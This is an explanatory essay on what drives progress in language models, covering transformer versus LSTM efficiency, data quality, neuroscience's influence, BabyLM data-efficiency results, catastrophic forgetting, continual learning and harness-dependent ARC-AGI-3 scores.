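An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries what it has read forward in a memory of fixed size. If a sentence depends on a name that appeared 500 words earlier, the error signal has to travel back through 500 steps to reach it. A transformer instead calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one, then combines information from all of them, weighted by relevance. This gives the error signal a direct route back to the name.

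Backpropagation trains both LSTMs and transformers, but the transformer's architecture makes credit assignment easier. A transformer can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, whereas an LSTM must process them one at a time.

This is good evidence that architecture can matter a great deal even when the learning rule stays the same. It also limits what Sutton's bitter lesson can explain. The transformer partly fits the lesson, because it has no built-in rules of grammar and gains more from extra computation than its predecessor did. But an LSTM is also a general method, and general methods differ in how well they use computing power, so researchers still have to find the better ones.

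The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, and the budget Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023 is over 100,000 times as large. The team also acknowledges that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs. The top two rows of the table still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller.

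The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years, even though the algorithm had not changed.

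### Better data and unpublished designs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the contributions of models and data. They took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. On a set of fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

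The training text used in 2019 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were collecting far more of the web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han found that improvements in recipe and data were mostly independent. Adding a separate effect for each accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores. But together, the 2025 recipe and data reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 15 compared with those of 2019, or 1.57 times a year, while the product of their separate savings is about 44. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested also saved less together than the product of their separate savings, a factor of 7.9 instead of 21.7.

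The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after language models had switched to transformers, so it leaves out the largest change in architecture. Both studies find that later changes to the model reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten in small experiments. Patel and Han add that this undervalues the work on models, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such work lets developers use more computation without making each calculation more productive. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

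Byrnes uses a small program called nanochat to show how different kinds of progress combine. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction is the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from improvements to the learning algorithm and architecture, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. He offers this split as a rough check on his account, and nobody has measured the factors separately.

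All these measurements come from models whose designs, data or computing budgets are at least partly public. Companies have published little about how they built the leading models of 2026, so these studies may miss important changes. The studies also barely cover reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early models trained to reason at length gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more initial training.

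*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, goes further and reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came entirely from later training and more computation for reinforcement learning. If this outsider's account is right, a new objective and more computing power produced some of the best-known recent gains without a new architecture or learning rule.

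### Did tuning require insight?

The search for a better balance between model size and data shows how far trial and error can go, which is some evidence against the view that good architectures take rare insight. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Later work traced the earlier advice partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because developers had to pay for many large runs to find it.

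Much of the work on data looks similar. Patel and Han report that Greenblatt said automated researchers could make many of these improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results.

The transformer has a better claim to be an insight, though its main component wasn't new. Translation programs already used attention, the weighting of words by relevance, alongside a recurrent network. In 2017, the transformer dropped the recurrent network and relied on attention instead. But researchers also needed computing power to discover how good the idea was. Gundlach and colleagues explain that a change whose value grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

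Byrnes connects this history to an older debate. One side thinks that developers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for whatever they are trying to do. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Christiano, who imagined graduate students of 1990 catching up with modern AI. The other side expects thousands of person-years of further work to improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks LLMs support the first side, because the core learning algorithm and architecture have probably improved less than tenfold since the transformer. He calls the evidence fairly weak and notes that he has no experience training LLMs.

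His reading doesn't settle how many changes as large as the transformer remain to be found. If most tuning reaches a limit, further progress depends more on new architectures, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude. They found long periods of small refinements with an occasional large jump. On this evidence, finding a good architecture is hard because large improvements are rare and difficult to recognise, while small adjustments mostly take patience and computing power.

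But the transformer is architecture in the narrower sense, a single network that repeats similar layers. People who think the brain's architecture explains its intelligence usually mean its division into parts with different jobs and training signals. None of the changes these studies measured involved such a division, so the history provides little evidence for or against their view.

### Has AI left neuroscience behind?

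The architecture of convolutional networks is the clearest case of neuroscience helping AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in cats' visual cortex that responded to an edge in one small part of the view, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with this arrangement in 1980. Engineers later used the same arrangement in convolutional networks, which they trained by backpropagation.

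In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations to trace how ideas move between the fields. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. He found that the connection is growing but narrow, and that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

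On 27 October, the magazine published *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo about how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might still meet. Sussillo is a Stanford neuroscientist who has also worked in industry for nearly twenty years, at Google Brain and Meta's Reality Labs. According to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, the essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI will probably keep moving away from neuroscience.

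Others think this account gives neuroscience too little credit. A reply to Duarte in The Transmitter argues that citations may miss the influence of people trained in neuroscience. Hassabis, for example, earned a doctorate in the field before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues, including Sussillo, LeCun and Marblestone, called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that joins the fields. The two views are partly compatible, since neuroscience could have had a large influence decades ago and almost none on the latest designs.

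People who expect AI to succeed without neuroscience often compare it to flight, because aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* answers that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. It also repeats an argument from Zador and colleagues that aircraft designers don't aim to match everything a bird can do, whereas many AI researchers aim to match human intelligence. An aeroplane is faster than any bird and doesn't need to land on a twig, but a machine that lacked some part of human intelligence might not count as generally intelligent.

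That reply shows why the target matters, but not that copying the brain is the only way to reach it. A more general objection is that success with backpropagation on some tasks doesn't show that it will work on all of them. Since 2012, systems trained this way have learned to recognise objects, write fluently and solve hard mathematical problems. Each success removes one reason to think that a new learning principle is necessary, but the abilities these systems still lack may be the ones that need it.

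Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that companies now pay for separate training environments to teach AI systems skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if a machine that learned like a person were close, because such a machine could pick up these skills on the job. His argument counts against a human-like learner arriving soon, but it doesn't rule out that training on enough separate skills could produce a system that can handle new ones without learning as a person does.

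Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, also expects scaling to dominate less. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

The record may also understate what other approaches could do. One question in the notes to Metacast's podcast with Sussillo, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, is whether the field is locked into transformers running on graphics processors. A design that suits the available chips attracts users, who improve its software and tuning, which makes it harder for other designs to compete. Brain-inspired designs have had much less of this help, so their small share of past progress is weak evidence about how well they could work.

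Zador said on a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter that studying development and evolution might help AI learn from less data. Developers have so far made up for inefficient learning wherever they could collect more text, label more pictures or generate more problems with checkable answers. More efficient learning would help most where examples are scarce, as they are for a person in the first week of a new job.

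## Do people still learn in ways machines cannot, and is the learning algorithm the reason?

People who think machines still lack something usually point to two gaps. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM needs, and an adult keeps learning for life, while an LLM's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. A better learning algorithm in the brain could explain both gaps, but so could differences in the other ingredients.

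### How much language does a learner need?

Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 12. Developers typically train LLMs on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Even one trillion is more than 10,000 times the child's total.

Researchers can study this gap through BabyLM, a yearly contest to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The contest lets them compare training methods on the same limited input, though it doesn't ask for a full simulation of a child (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the fourth round (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

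The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by 6 May 2026, partway through the round, the best scores were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. The English model learned from about 100 million words and the others from 50 million.

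*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama. But all fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. In separate work at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

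So models trained with existing methods can learn much of a language's grammar from 100 million words. Wilcox et al. (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the first round, but added that the models didn't learn in a way plausible for a child. For example, the 2025 rules let a model read its 100 million words ten times.

The organisers trained two networks of similar size on the same words, making ten passes through the text. One used GPT-2's architecture, learned only to predict the next word, and scored 55.4 on the language tasks. The other, GPT-BERT, had a newer architecture and also learned to fill in missing words. It scored 62.7, and no new entry in that track beat it. Both learned by backpropagation, so the learning rule can't explain the difference. The newer architecture and the added training task may explain it, but the learning rates also differed by a factor of more than 100,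 so some of the gain may come from tuning.

### Is the comparison with a child fair?

Comparing how children and machines learn is unfair because children start with an inheritance from evolution, but that doesn't explain the gap between them. What children inherit could be a useful architecture, evolved reward functions or a better learning algorithm, and engineers would still need to find out which.

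Children also see, hear and touch things. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million), similar to the amount of text used to train a large LLM.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern replies that most of those bytes are redundant, because someone looking at a computer screen sees almost the same thing from second to second. He adds that training on images as well as text has not made networks much more efficient learners, and that many blind or deaf people have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is a good reply to an argument based only on the number of bytes. But a blind child still hears, touches and moves, so the example shows only that general intelligence doesn't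 depend on one particular sense.

Active exploration could matter more, because a learner who chooses its own examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose a machine switches on above some setting between 1 and 1,000. Someone who tries the middle of the remaining range each time will find that setting in about ten tries, while someone who sees the results of random settings may need hundreds. Gwern doubts that children explore this cleverly, since they watch the same video hundreds of times and often seem to press buttons at random. These are casual observations, though, and a child may still learn something from watching a video again.

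BabyLM has tested weak versions of both ideas. In 2024, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' models, and the only such entry in 2025 also did worse than the organisers' models. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied held the entrants back. In another track, a larger model corrected or scored what a small one wrote. This worked less well than training on ordinary text, but a model that receives corrections still isn't choosing what to find out.

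The gap also exists partly because an LLM learns much more than a child does. It learns chemistry, case law and dozens of languages from trillions of words of text. The gap is much smaller for grammar alone.

### Could a much larger network learn from much less?

Gwern's own explanation doesn't require a new learning rule. He thinks people generalise well because their brains are huge compared with the amount they learn from. GPT-3 had perhaps one weight for every 500 connections in a brain, yet it was trained on vastly more text than any person reads. In his view, training an ordinary LLM finds the nearest solution that fits the data, usually a mixture of memorised text and statistical shortcuts.

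He models the escape from such solutions on an effect called grokking. A small network learning a type of arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long afterwards, with steady pressure to keep the weights small, the network sometimes switches to a general rule and starts getting new examples right.

Gwern proposes a network with 10 to 100 trillion weights that learns from about as much text as a BabyLM model. Its learning rate would repeatedly rise very high and then fall. The high rates would throw the network out of memorised solutions, which he calls catapulting, and the low rates would let it improve the solution it reached next. The network would perform badly until late in training and remember little of what it had read, much as people can't recite a page they have just read. Gwern thinks this could also explain why children develop in spurts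 and say odd things as they learn.

The experiment would be expensive but possible. Training takes about six operations per weight per word, so one pass through 100 million words would take a model with 100 trillion weights about 6 × 10²² operations. That is around five times what Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a typical notable model of 2023. A thousand passes would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which only the largest companies could afford.

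Gwern's proposal has some support, since larger networks tend to learn more from each example. But researchers have mostly studied grokking on tiny problems, and Gwern calls the proposal speculative. It is also flexible enough to account for sleep, childhood amnesia and people with extraordinary memories, which makes it easy to fit to facts already known. In the 2025 BabyLM round, more computation didn't reliably improve results in the two text-only tracks. This hardly tests the proposal, because Gwern's network would be almost a million times larger than the organisers' models.

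If he is right, what's missing is a larger network and a different training schedule. The schedule is part of the learning algorithm, but gradient descent would still determine how each weight changes. Byrnes, who expects a simple core of intelligence in the cortex, would have to explain how such a network succeeded without that core.

### Why new learning erases old learning

A network that learns one thing after another tends to lose what it learned first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they have known about it for more than 35 years. Suppose a network has to judge whether birds can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has one weight for feathers and another for a red breast, and it adds up the weights of whatever features it sees. A robin has both features and a penguin has only feathers. Both weights start at 0, and each lesson continues until the answer for that bird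 is right:

| After a lesson on | Feathers weight | Red breast weight | Answer for robin | Answer for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penguin again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first penguin lesson makes the robin answer worse because the two birds share a weight. Alternating the lessons fixes this, and the weights approach 0 and 1, which give the right answer for both birds. In an LLM, a huge number of facts share weights, so training only on new material can damage knowledge that seems unrelated.

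In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps similar ones separate. It later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new, like the alternating lessons in the table. Having two systems is a difference in architecture, and both could use familiar learning rules.

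Developers can mix old data with new in the same way, so they don't have to train a model from scratch to update it. They still normally freeze the weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model that learned from every conversation could gradually lose its original training, and malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests may stop being valid if a model keeps changing afterwards.

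### Can a frozen model learn by taking notes?

A model with fixed weights can still use new information by reading a long document in its context window (the text it can process at once), searching a database or writing notes for itself. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems with these aids to become indistinguishable from people who learn continually.

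Byrnes thinks LLMs can't learn to do this by imitating people. Suppose a model trains on the words of someone who spends months mastering a subject. The person's brain changes throughout those months, but the model's weights stay fixed after training. To imitate the person, the model would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the brain's connections using only its temporary activity.

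Byrnes imagines an LLM whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and nothing derived from it. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asks it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A transformer processes each word in a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first have to work out what a matrix is, then what multiplying matrices means, and so on, and it would have to repeat this work for every word it writes. A student who spent a few weeks with the same books would find the early chapters easy because her brain had changed.

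An opponent in the discussion replied that writing gets around the limit. The last layer's result can go into the next word, which then becomes input to the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words can take up to 100,000 steps in sequence. It could write itself a clear explanation of a matrix and build on that later, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing helpful notes. Byrnes answered that such notes amount to another textbook, and that if no textbook can convey eigenvectors to the model in a single pass, its own notes can't either.

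Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's argument is strongest for subjects where each new idea depends on several others, and much weaker for most of what people learn in a new job, such as where the files are or which customer dislikes phone calls. His opponent also thinks models could automate AI research without inventing anything as new as linear algebra once was, because the field's main ideas are already in their training data.

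Periodic retraining is a stronger reply. A model could work with notes during the day, and a separate program could use them to update its weights overnight. Byrnes leaves open whether this would work, but says the continual learning would then come from the program running gradient descent, not from imitation. That is consistent with his claim about imitation, but it also means a known learning algorithm, used in a new arrangement, could give machines the kind of learning they now lack.

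### Systems that change their weights in use

Several research systems already update some of their weights while running. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger frozen one. Surprising input changes the small network's weights through a form of gradient descent. In November 2025, Google introduced Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

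A common way to adjust a model is to freeze its weights and add a small set of new ones, which developers usually have to train. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, for which it trained a second network to produce the new weights immediately from a document. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as continual learning in the full sense.

These systems are still far from learning as people do. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google tested how well it remembered, not whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it faces. Ali Behrouz, who led the Nested Learning work, doubted that Nested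 Learning was enough by itself.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns during use. It consists of simple grid games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Players score higher if they need fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a later rescoring.

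ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

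| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in both harnesses and didn't change while it played, so a new learning rule can't explain the difference between the columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extended reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

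OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving its reasoning and compressing its history tripled its scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these two settings.

Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for members of the public who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning from less experience even after machines could finish the games.

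Astra's notes are some evidence against Byrnes's view of what notes can do. Astra invented its own shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze and later added rules for combat and moving guards. Still, a grid game has far fewer new ideas that build on one another than linear algebra does. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

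The result also does not show how Astra acquired its ability to learn games. OpenAI may have used a new learning method during training, or trained the model with the same memory features, which would have made the standard harness unfamiliar. Playing a game also does not change Astra's weights. A person who plays for a month may become a better player in general, but Astra would need further training, or notes that carried over between games, to do the same.

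Learning from the context window doesn't remove the need for huge amounts of training text, either. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from examples in context. They cite earlier research in which the circuits needed for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text. Models that learn quickly from context have first learned slowly from far more language than a person ever hears.

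### What Sutton, LeCun and Karpathy think is missing

Despite his "bitter lesson", Sutton doesn't think scaling LLMs is the way forward. He told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn what people would say, but have no goal of their own and don't find out what happens when they act. He wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions throughout their lives. He is mainly asking for different objectives and experience, but he also criticised the algorithm itself, saying that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well.

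LeCun puts more weight on architecture. He thinks a system should learn from video to predict how the world will change, predicting abstract features rather than individual pixels, and then use those predictions to plan. On this view, text is a poor source because much of what a child knows about falling cups and closing doors is never written down. Astra built working models of unfamiliar games, which is some evidence against his view, but the games' grids are much simpler than everyday physical settings.

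Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change to the algorithms behind LLMs. He puts continual learning "three or four or five" big papers away, according to the publication Transformer. Like Gwern, he thinks LLMs memorize too much. He told Patel in October 2025 that he would like to strip out much of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems and look up facts.

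In a 2022 call for joint research, Zador and colleagues proposed a different test of progress. In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal would have to match a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. They argued that human reasoning rests on abilities to sense and move that evolved long before it. They asked for researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI, shared simulations for testing artificial animals, and more basic research on how brains compute.

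Machines are further from passing that test than from mastering grid games. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a factory supplies similar parts in a predictable place, while a beaver has to build with whatever branches it can find in a river that keeps moving them.
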